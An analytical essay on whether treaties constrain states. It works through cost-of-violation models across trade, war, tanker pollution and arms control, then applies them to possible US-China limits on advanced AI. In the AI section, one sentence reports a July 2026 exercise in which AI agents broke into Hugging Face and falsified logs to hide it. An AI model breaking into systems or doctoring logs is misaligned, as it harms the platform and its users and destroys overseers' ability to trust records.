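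Treaties on trade and finance showed clear benefits, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security did not, on average. Poirier, who co-wrote the study, and Hoffman summarise the results in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Outside trade and finance, they found that treaties did better with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

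These findings give the cost theory some support. Under that theory, a state with something to gain will go on violating a treaty that reveals violations but doesn't penalize them, and the weak results for transparency fit that prediction. They fit less well with the view of Chayes and Chayes, who emphasize reporting and discussion. But states choose whether to accept enforcement mechanisms. Governments that intend to comply lose little by agreeing to sanctions, so treaties with sanctions may succeed because the states that sign them already intended to comply.

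Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This looks like evidence against the cost-of-violation argument, but it is less clear than it looks, because a country can respond to a broken trade agreement by closing its own market even if the treaty doesn't provide for it, and the study did not code for such penalties.

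Newer work supports the result for trade but raises doubts about its cause. The 2025 working paper *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds that membership of the WTO or GATT increased trade on average, though the estimates differ across papers in size and even direction. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) assembled 77,000 agreements from 1800 to 2020 and found that trade between two countries tends to rise after they make treaties. They also found that a dominant power encourages treaty-making, and they use treaties as a sign of how closely countries are aligned. If friendly countries both sign more treaties and trade more, some of the extra trade would have happened without the treaties.

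The timing of the effects in the 2022 study raises the same problem. They looked largest when researchers measured them from signature. Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders that they were much smaller from ratification, and that there were none from the treaty's entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change governments through the contacts and public attention they bring. But we would also expect this pattern if governments signed when they were already changing course, as von Stein believes they did with Article VIII.

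Using Z-statistics limits what the averages can show. For an effect of the same size, a sample four times as large roughly doubles the Z-statistic. A trivial change in a huge set of trade figures can therefore score higher than a large fall in torture measured in a few dozen countries. A score near zero may also be due only to poor data. The title of the 2022 paper is stronger than this method can support, because a treaty may have had an effect that the method failed to detect.

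The study is also limited in what it can show about the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The convention had the worst results of any treaty in the study, including increases in child labour, but nearly every country has joined it, so there are almost no non-members for comparison. The team rated only two of the 82 studies as being at serious risk of bias, but this is not very reassuring because careful scholars strongly disagreed about Article VIII using the same data.

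### Reciprocity between enemies

War is a hard test of treaty compliance because each side is already trying to hurt the other. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow examined how the two sides in twentieth-century interstate wars behaved on issues such as poison gas, prisoners and civilians. He found that each side's conduct tended to match its enemy's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies also complied better, but only when they had ratified the treaty.

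Reciprocity worked best for poison gas and worst for the protection of civilians. An army normally uses gas only when its commanders decide to, and the victims know who did it. A soldier who shoots a prisoner or a villager may be acting against orders, and the enemy often cannot tell one man's crime from a policy. If the enemy retaliates anyway, it may set off reprisals that neither government wanted.

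Morrow's results support the cost-of-violation argument, because states complied best where a violation was likely to bring a recognisable response in kind. They also suggest that the law adds something to the threat of retaliation, since that threat alone would not explain why it mattered whether the two sides had signed anything. Perhaps each side learns from ratification what the other regards as a violation, which makes the response more predictable.

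However, the two sides' conduct may have matched because something else made both behave well or badly. In the Second World War, Germany treated British and American prisoners far better than Soviet ones, of whom about three million died. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, so this fits Morrow's pattern. But the Nazis also regarded the war in the east as a racial war of extermination, and it is hard to believe Soviet ratification would have changed much.

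In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco looked only at civilians and found no evidence that states killed fewer of them if they had ratified the treaties protecting them. That is consistent with Morrow's finding that reciprocity is weakest in the treatment of civilians.

### Oil at sea

A study of tankers handles the selection problem better than most, because it compares two rules that the same countries made about the same pollution. After an oil tanker delivered its cargo, the crew used to fill the empty tanks with seawater to steady the ship, then pump the oily water overboard before the next loading. Governments tried for decades to limit how much oil crews could discharge this way. In the 1970s, under the treaty known as MARPOL, they also began to require equipment that would prevent the problem, such as separate tanks used only for seawater and a system for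 washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), Ronald Mitchell found that tanker owners largely ignored treaty limits on discharging oil at sea but almost universally installed the equipment the treaties required, such as separate tanks for ballast water. Surveys by oil companies in the 1970s put average discharges at about three times the legal limit for the companies' own tankers and about thirty times for independently owned ones. By 1991, well over 90% of large tankers had the required equipment. The separate tanks cost owners more than obeying the discharge limits would have, because they took up space that could have carried cargo.

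The difference was partly that missing tanks were easier to detect than illegal discharges. A crew could discharge oil far from land or at night, and even if a patrol aircraft found the slick, investigators still had to work out which ship had left it. If they succeeded, the coastal state usually had to send the evidence to the country where the ship was registered, which often had little interest in prosecuting. Inspectors could check for the required tanks at any port the ship visited. An owner who wanted to omit the tanks would also have needed the cooperation of a shipyard, an insurer and one of the private societies that certify ships.

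MARPOL also changed the penalty by allowing countries to detain a ship that lacked the equipment, or refuse it entry to port, without a court conviction. A large tanker loses a lot of money each day it is idle. Few countries used this power, but the United States did, and not many tanker owners could afford to give up the American market.

Some invented numbers illustrate why owners might have obeyed the more expensive rule but not the cheaper one. Suppose an owner saves 100 by leaving out the tanks, has a 90 per cent chance of meeting an inspector who will act, and loses 150 if the ship cannot trade. The expected penalty is 135, which is more than he saves, so he installs the tanks. Now suppose a crew saves 5 by discharging oil illegally and faces a fine of 50, but has only a 2 per cent chance of being caught. The expected penalty is 1, which is less than the crew saves, so it discharges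 the oil.

This is some of the strongest evidence for the cost theory. Both rules had the same purpose and applied to the same countries and industry, so the equipment rule's success can't be explained by saying that only willing states had signed it. Habit and respect for law also don't easily explain why the same companies obeyed one rule and not the other. But the rules differed in other ways. An owner decides about equipment once, when ordering or refitting a ship, whereas a crew decides about discharges on every voyage. Chayes and Chayes could point out that the equipment rule was also clearer and easier to administer. And the United States had threatened to impose its own equipment rules, so some owners might have installed the tanks without a treaty.

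The larger difficulty is that the violators were shipping companies, not states. Once a tanker is in port, the local authorities have the same power over it as over anything else in their territory, and they can refuse to let it leave. Other states' inspectors cannot reach a government that breaks a treaty inside its own borders, much as they could not reach the tanker at sea.

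## What does the record of arms control show?

In arms control, the possible violator is the government itself. Governments have strong reasons to cheat, since they may think their survival depends on the banned weapon, and domestic courts rarely interfere. The cost-of-violation argument should therefore hold here. If states gave up weapons they valued without fearing any penalty, that would cast serious doubt on the argument.

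### Poison gas

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states promised not to use poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war. They could still make and store both, and the Protocol provided for no inspections or penalties. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to use gas against any enemy that used it first. By 1939 all the main European powers were parties. The United States had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

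Both sides in Europe held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, yet apart from a few isolated or disputed incidents, neither used it on the battlefield. Nazi Germany did murder prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, but the prisoners could not retaliate. A gas attack on the battlefield could be detected without inspectors, and the penalty would have been severe. In a 1943 warning that Glennon quotes, Roosevelt promised retaliation against munition centres, seaports and other military targets throughout the enemy's territory.

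Records of the time suggest that governments did think in these terms. In 1940 British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on the beaches if the Germans landed, even if the Germans had not used it first. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and called it absurd to bring morality into the matter. They advised against it, partly because Germany would reply in kind. Germany had a nerve agent, tabun, that the Allies lacked, but German experts thought the Allies probably had something similar, and this mistaken belief helped restrain Germany.

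The Protocol bound Italy in its wars with both Ethiopia and Britain, but Italy used gas only against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate in kind. Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928, and it dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia, also a party, in 1935 and 1936. The League of Nations imposed sanctions that left out oil, then lifted them in 1936. A few years later Italy fought Britain, which could have retaliated, and did not use gas.

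Factors other than the threat of retaliation may also have discouraged the use of gas. Gas was awkward for armies that wanted to advance quickly, and the German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from it. Both would have made compliance easier. The Protocol may also have made each side's response more predictable, but the United States refrained from using gas without being a party, so the legal obligation probably explains little of the restraint.

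### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins in types and quantities suited to peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, so a laboratory's equipment often does not show whether its work is legal. The convention does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

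The Soviet Union joined the Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged it in 1992.

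Even then the penalty was small. The British and American governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they wanted his cooperation on Germany and on other arms treaties. Since detection was unlikely and punishment was mild, the cost inequality predicts that a state which wanted these weapons would build them.

The Soviet Union's reasons for wanting biological weapons are less clear. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, after advisers told him that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. Documents that predate the treaty therefore show that the United States had little to gain from cheating. The Soviet Union also had a nuclear arsenal, so by the American reasoning it too should have had little to gain. Our main evidence that it thought otherwise is that it built the weapons.

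Inspections are the obvious remedy, and negotiators spent years drafting a protocol to add them. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and put national security and commercial secrets at risk.

### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory from this kind of objection. They ask why rivals so rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals who arm against each other often end up poorer with roughly the same balance of power. Both would be better off agreeing to keep that balance at lower cost. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because it leaves open why states don't dispel that fear by letting each other inspect their arms.

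In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. If the second state expects the first to arm, it may attack or start an arms race, which is costly for both. An agreement avoids that cost, and the saving is available to reward the first state for complying. Call the saving *S*. Let *k* be what it costs the first state to try to arm in secret, *a* the chance that the attempt succeeds before the other side can react, and *W* what success would be worth to it, compared with being caught and punished. Finally, let *m* be the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

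[*a* + *m*(1 − *a*)] × *S* ≥ *a* × *W* − *k*.

The right side is what a state can expect to gain by cheating. The left side is the chance that its cheating is discovered, multiplied by the reward it would then lose. Cheating is discovered if monitoring catches it before it succeeds, or if it succeeds, because the state will then show off its new weapon to get better terms.

Suppose that *k* is 1, *a* is 0.2, *W* is 30 and *S* is 10. Cheating is worth 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5, so the state complies if the chance of exposure is at least one half, which requires *m* to be at least 0.375. If the weapon were worth 45, *m* would have to be at least 0.75. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the *transparency requirement*, and they call an agreement without inspections a closed deal. States can make a closed deal if spies and satellites alone meet the requirement. Otherwise, the state has to let inspectors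 in.

An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns where the base is weak, and his government might use that knowledge to attack it or to arm more effectively. So there is also a maximum amount of openness that the inspected state can accept, which Coe and Vaynman call the *security requirement*. Without this limit, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond exactly as it would have with no agreement, so it would risk nothing by trying one. In the example, *m* has to be at least 0.375. If an *m* of even 0.3 would make an attack worthwhile, no agreement is possible, although both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

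Coe and Vaynman show that better detection can raise the cost of compliance as well as the cost of violation, because an honest state may be less safe once it has let inspectors in. The simple version of the cost inequality assumes that better detection raises only the cost of violation.

Their most striking case is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while also trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to see the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but also housed Saddam. They wanted to question the office that had concealed the weapons, but the same office ran his bodyguard. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of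 this kind. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it hoped to resume them after sanctions ended. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman also explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so the British Admiralty expected some source to report any new one. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain did not want inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. France was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, and British ministers feared that inspections would show how little that promise was worth.

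The evidence from these cases is good because much of it comes from officials writing in private at the time. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in the settings they studied account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. These settings were therefore important, but we can't infer from the figure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since some of these rivals may not have wanted limits in the first place. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that today, too, both sides have to be open to a deal before it matters whether anyone can verify one. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), also gives more weight to politics. According to New Books Network, it argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or unrest can make an agreement possible.

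### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best example of inspections that both sides could accept. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were small and moved on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. A state that hid some would have kept a weapon that its rival had destroyed.

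In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories working on stealth technology. In the second round, they proposed continuous monitoring at a single missile factory. A sensor at the gate would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both sides thought the chance of catching it was high enough.

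The Soviet change of mind is harder to assess. Coe and Vaynman report that political leaders decided the army's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength. The inspections had become less intrusive by then, but the leaders had also changed, and it is unclear which mattered more. The theory can't predict when a state will accept inspection if the main sign that the state considers inspection safe is that it accepts it.

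By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspections continued until 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile of prohibited range, and American officials later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. Russia denied this and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania broke the treaty. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019.

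If the accusation was right, as America's NATO allies agreed it was, American intelligence discovered the violation without inspectors. But the penalty came about a decade after the first tests, and it was mainly the end of the treaty. President Putin had complained since 2007 that other countries near Russia were building such missiles while Russia could not. The threat of withdrawal does little to deter a state that would be glad to see a treaty end. The United States also had a reason to accept the treaty's end, because China was not a party and had built a large force of these missiles.

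### North Korea

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, and they soon found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out.

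In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The other parties have never formally settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

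Verification worked here, at least for the plutonium, and the penalties were heavy. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test and by 2017 had banned most of its main exports. North Korea continued its weapons program, and experts now estimate that it has roughly 50 warheads. The sanctions have since weakened. In 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on sanctions violations.

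This fits the inequality if the Kim family valued the bomb more than everything the sanctions took away. They probably did, but that was not clear beforehand. In the 1990s many officials thought North Korea's nuclear program was a bargaining chip that it would give up for a good enough offer, and the 1994 deal rested partly on that view. The only way to check how much the family valued the bomb was to wait and see what North Korea did.

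### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, saying it could not admit American inspectors while NATO was seeking its defeat in Ukraine. This reason is very close to the one Coe and Vaynman would expect.

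Russia also stopped the required data exchanges but promised to respect the limits, and both sides said they continued to do so (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). President Trump later said that the treaty was being "grossly violated". The State Department's public judgement on 2024 was milder, saying that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. So the limits seem to have mostly held for three years without inspections. Each side could watch the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each had spare warheads in storage it could have loaded onto its missiles if the other exceeded the limits.

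The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the parties had used the one extension it allowed. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept and wanted a new treaty that included China. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks soon. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) reports its spokesman's complaint in late September that they should have started "yesterday". In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

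China's reluctance is easy to understand. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, including old ones awaiting dismantling (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). Equal limits would mean little to China now, and a limit at its present level would keep its arsenal much smaller than theirs.

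The expiry creates something close to the experiment that compliance research usually lacks. The weapons, the satellites and the two governments are the same as in January 2026, and only the legal limit has gone. If both countries stay near 1,550 warheads for years, fear of an arms race was probably the main restraint. If they load their spare warheads soon after the expiry, the treaty made a practical difference. Interpreting the result will take time, because adding warheads to a whole missile force is slow and each government was already planning for the end of the treaty.

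### The landmine withdrawals

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its parties from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks within four years. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which cites the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, which held more than 55 million mines. The treaty has no inspectors with a right to search, and relies on states' own reports and on researchers who investigate suspected use.

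In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The penalty was criticism, with the parties expressing "regret" at their annual meeting. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, thought "regret" was too weak.

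Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012. It now plans to start producing one million in 2028, and Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since used and produced mines, which the Landmine Monitor treats as a violation. The states whose support Ukraine most needs have done little to punish it, and the United States itself sent Ukraine mines in 2024.

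### Does a lawful exit count against the treaty?

Someone who doubts that treaties bind states can point out that the five countries kept the ban while they felt safe and left when they wanted mines. The United States also left the INF Treaty lawfully, and North Korea claimed to have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty lawfully. If a state can leave a treaty whenever its rules become a burden, the treaty doesn't seem to make the state do anything it wouldn't do anyway.

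This argument confuses a treaty's validity with its practical force. A state that gives notice and waits is following the law of treaties, and the wait makes sense only if the treaty still applies to it. As with Austria's State Treaty, this care is hard to reconcile with Glennon's view that conduct alone can end consent. Finland and Poland do not seem to have thought that wanting mines released them from the treaty. They held parliamentary votes and gave formal notice, although openly defying the treaty would probably have brought them little more than criticism.

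The exits are mixed evidence of the treaty's practical force. Finland probably would not have destroyed a million mines without the treaty, since it now plans to replace them. The treaty therefore changed Finland's conduct for over a decade, and the effect will last at least until 2028. But Finland left once it badly wanted the weapon. The five states' six-month wait is also weak evidence of the treaty's force, because none of them was at war and they had few mines to lay.

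Whether a dissatisfied state leaves an agreement or cheats seems to depend on what it would lose by leaving. Suppose a banned weapon is worth 10 to a state if its rivals stay disarmed, but only 2 if they arm as well. If the state leaves openly, its rivals will arm, and it gets 2. If it cheats in secret, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and a penalty of 15, it can expect 10 − (0.1 × 15) = 8.5. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position over biological weapons, and it cheated. Finland was in a different position when it left the ban on mines. Russia had never given up mines, so Finland lost no Russian restraint by leaving, and secret mines would not have deterred an invader.

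An easy exit may therefore reduce cheating, but it also lets members leave when the treaty matters most. The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty tried to prevent this by barring members from leaving during a war. The rule kept Ukraine in the treaty but did not stop it from laying mines, and it gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave before any war reached them.

### Testing the inequality

The inequality works best where we can estimate the costs using evidence from before the outcome. Poison gas is the clearest case, because Roosevelt publicly threatened retaliation, British officials wrote down their reasoning, and Italy treated enemies who could retaliate differently from those who could not. The battleship treaties also fit. The Soviet germ weapons programme fits in part, since anyone reading the Convention in 1972 could see that detection was unlikely, but the programme's value to Soviet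 leaders was much less obvious.

The cost-of-violation argument does worst with Iraq. Its simple inequality assumes that only states that cheat are punished, but Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes and was invaded anyway. A government should consider how much *more* likely it is to be punished if it cheats than if it complies. Suppose the penalty is 15, and other states impose it with a probability of 0.8 on a state that cheats and 0.3 on one that complies. Cheating then adds only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 to the expected penalty, so a state that could gain 10 by cheating would do so. The simple version predicts that it would comply, because the full expected penalty for cheating is 0.8 × 15 = 12. Iraq was not wholly innocent, since it obstructed inspections it had accepted, but a government that expects an attack whatever it does has little reason to disarm.

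In other cases, we can infer how a government weighed its options only after it has acted. We now say that North Korea's leaders valued the bomb more than trade, and that Russia did not mind losing the INF Treaty. Both explanations are plausible, and Putin's complaints in 2007 give the second some support in advance. But if North Korea had traded away its programme in 1994 and kept its word, we would say just as confidently that sanctions and fuel oil had outweighed the value of a bomb. When a government believes it needs a weapon to survive, the gain from cheating is usually the largest factor in its decision and the one outsiders know least about.

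## Would breaking an AI agreement cost a state more than keeping it?

When the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, each knew roughly what those missiles could do. An agreement to limit the most powerful AI would cover systems that nobody has built yet, so governments would have to guess what they were giving up and what a cheater might gain. States have made no such agreement. Existing instruments deal with other matters, and none sets a penalty large enough to deter a government.

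### What exists in late 2026

The first AI treaty meant to be legally binding is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members. The European Union ratified it in May, but this does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member. After the EU ratified, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no date of entry into force.

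The convention would do little to limit powerful AI even if it were in force. It excludes national defence, doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. Parties must report on what they have done and discuss problems at a conference, but they face no sanctions. The United States signed it in 2024, and China took no part in the negotiations.

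President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not an agreement between states. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. A company that broke its promise might lose some public trust, but other governments would have no claim under the accord against the company or the United States.

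The United States and China have also begun to talk. The idea came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. By mid-November, they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

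Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or how they would apply.

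None of this limits how powerful a system either country may build. Even the promise about military decisions would be hard to check, because a commander who approves every machine recommendation within seconds leaves much the same record as a commander who considers each one.

### What would a state give up?

*International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) describes several controls on AI development, including a rule that other states must approve an advanced system before anyone trains it. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train AI systems above a certain level of ability. According to the cost-of-violation argument, each country would comply only if the expected penalty for breaking the agreement was greater than what it gave up by keeping it.

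The economic part of that cost is the extra income from systems above the limit. Companies could still sell the AI they already have, so the loss would be smaller than the value of the whole industry. Nobody can measure it while the forbidden systems do not exist. Trump has said he is open to reasonable regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. That is some evidence of how he sees the cost, but not an estimate of it.

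The military part depends on what the rival does. If both countries stop at the same level, neither gains on the other, but a country that secretly continues may get far ahead. It also matters who is leading when the limit starts. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Under a limit, the United States would therefore lose its lead once China reached the same level, and China would lose its chance to overtake.

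The United States and China both pay to compete over powerful AI, which is good evidence that both expect a large gain from it. The United States gives up sales by keeping its best chips from China, and China is building its own chip industry. But the size of the gain is a guess, and so is the share that a state could get only by exceeding a particular limit.

### Would anyone notice?

Violations should be easier to attribute than cyberattacks. Training the most advanced systems takes large data centres, which stand on some state's territory, so an outsider who found a forbidden project would usually know which government to blame. Recognising a violation is harder, because the same buildings and chips can train a forbidden system or run a permitted one, much as a factory between the wars could make airliners or bombers. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its computers are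 doing.

A government may not know what is happening in its own country either, because private companies build most of these systems. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Without such rules, a government might break an agreement unknowingly, and a larger penalty would not prevent that.

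No state has had to find another's secret AI project under a treaty, so any figure for the chance of detection is a guess. Experience with arms control suggests only that the chance will be low if each side relies on the other's word and the violation looks like ordinary business.

### How could others punish the United States or China?

Both countries can veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, and neither accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The remaining penalties are mostly economic, and there is better evidence about these than about any other part of the inequality. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and, days before the Shenzhen meeting, extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China can restrict exports of rare earths and of minerals such as gallium and germanium.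 The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist advising China not to reimpose its rare earth controls, because that would wreck the trade truce.

These measures can hurt a country, but each side already uses some of them to compete, and only the penalties that a violation would add can deter it. Suppose all the economic measures together would cost a country 15, but its rival already imposes measures that cost it 9. Breaking the agreement then adds at most 6, which cannot deter a country that would gain 10 from the breach, even if it is certain to be caught. The United States could use chips as a penalty only if it first sold China more of them, or promised to, and then threatened to stop. Trump said in November that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept China getting none.

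The threat may also be weakening. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was trying to develop its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind. If so, the threat will still matter for some time, but each year of restriction gives China more reason to develop its own supply.

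### A penalty can be too large

Larger penalties can deter states from joining an agreement as well as from breaking it. An honest member always runs some risk that others will punish it by mistake, and a larger penalty would make that mistake more harmful.

Let *V* be what membership is worth to a state, for example because others restrain themselves too, and let *K* be what it costs to follow the rules. A member that cheats saves *K* and gains a further *G* from its secret work, but spends *H* on hiding it. Let *F* be the penalty, *p* the chance that a cheater suffers it, and *h* the chance that an honest member does. Complying is better than cheating if

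(*p* − *h*) × *F* > *K* + *G* − *H*.

Joining and complying is better than staying outside, which counts as zero, if

*V* − *K* − *h* × *F* > 0.

Suppose that *V* is 8, *K* is 3, *G* is 9 and *H* is 2, so that cheating brings a net gain of 10. If others punish a cheater with a probability of 0.8 and an honest member with a probability of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 14.3 to deter cheating and be less than 50 to make joining worthwhile. But if the probability of punishing an honest member rises to 0.3, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter cheating and be less than 16.7 to make joining worthwhile, so no penalty can do both. This is a serious problem for an AI agreement, since it may be hard to tell forbidden training from permitted work.

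The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. A promise of restraint from countries with no advanced AI is worth little to the United States. Suppose *V* is 10 multiplied by the share of the world's leading AI capacity that the agreement covers and can verify. With a penalty of 20 and a 0.1 chance of a mistake, a state will join only if that share is more than half. If the share can exceed half only when both the United States and China are members, each may wait for the other to join first.

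Real states may be harder to attract than the model suggests. In the model, staying outside is worth nothing, but a country that stays outside may benefit from everyone else's restraint while continuing to build powerful AI. Baker proposes rewarding members with access to the most advanced systems, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. That might bring in many smaller countries, but it offers little to the two that already build those systems.

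### A lead that nobody can punish

The analysis so far has not considered when the penalty arrives. If a forbidden AI system gave its owner a decisive lead, a late penalty would be worthless because the violator would be too strong for anyone to punish.

Suppose a country starts a secret project that will take six months. If the others stop it in time, the country gets nothing from the project and suffers a penalty of *L*. If they don't, it gets a decisive lead worth *W* and no penalty. With *s* as the chance that they stop it in time, the country complies if

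*s* × *L* > (1 − *s*) × *W*.

With a penalty of 15 and a lead worth 100, *s* has to be at least 0.87. In the original example, where the gain was 10 and others could impose the same penalty at any time, a two-thirds chance of detection and response was enough.

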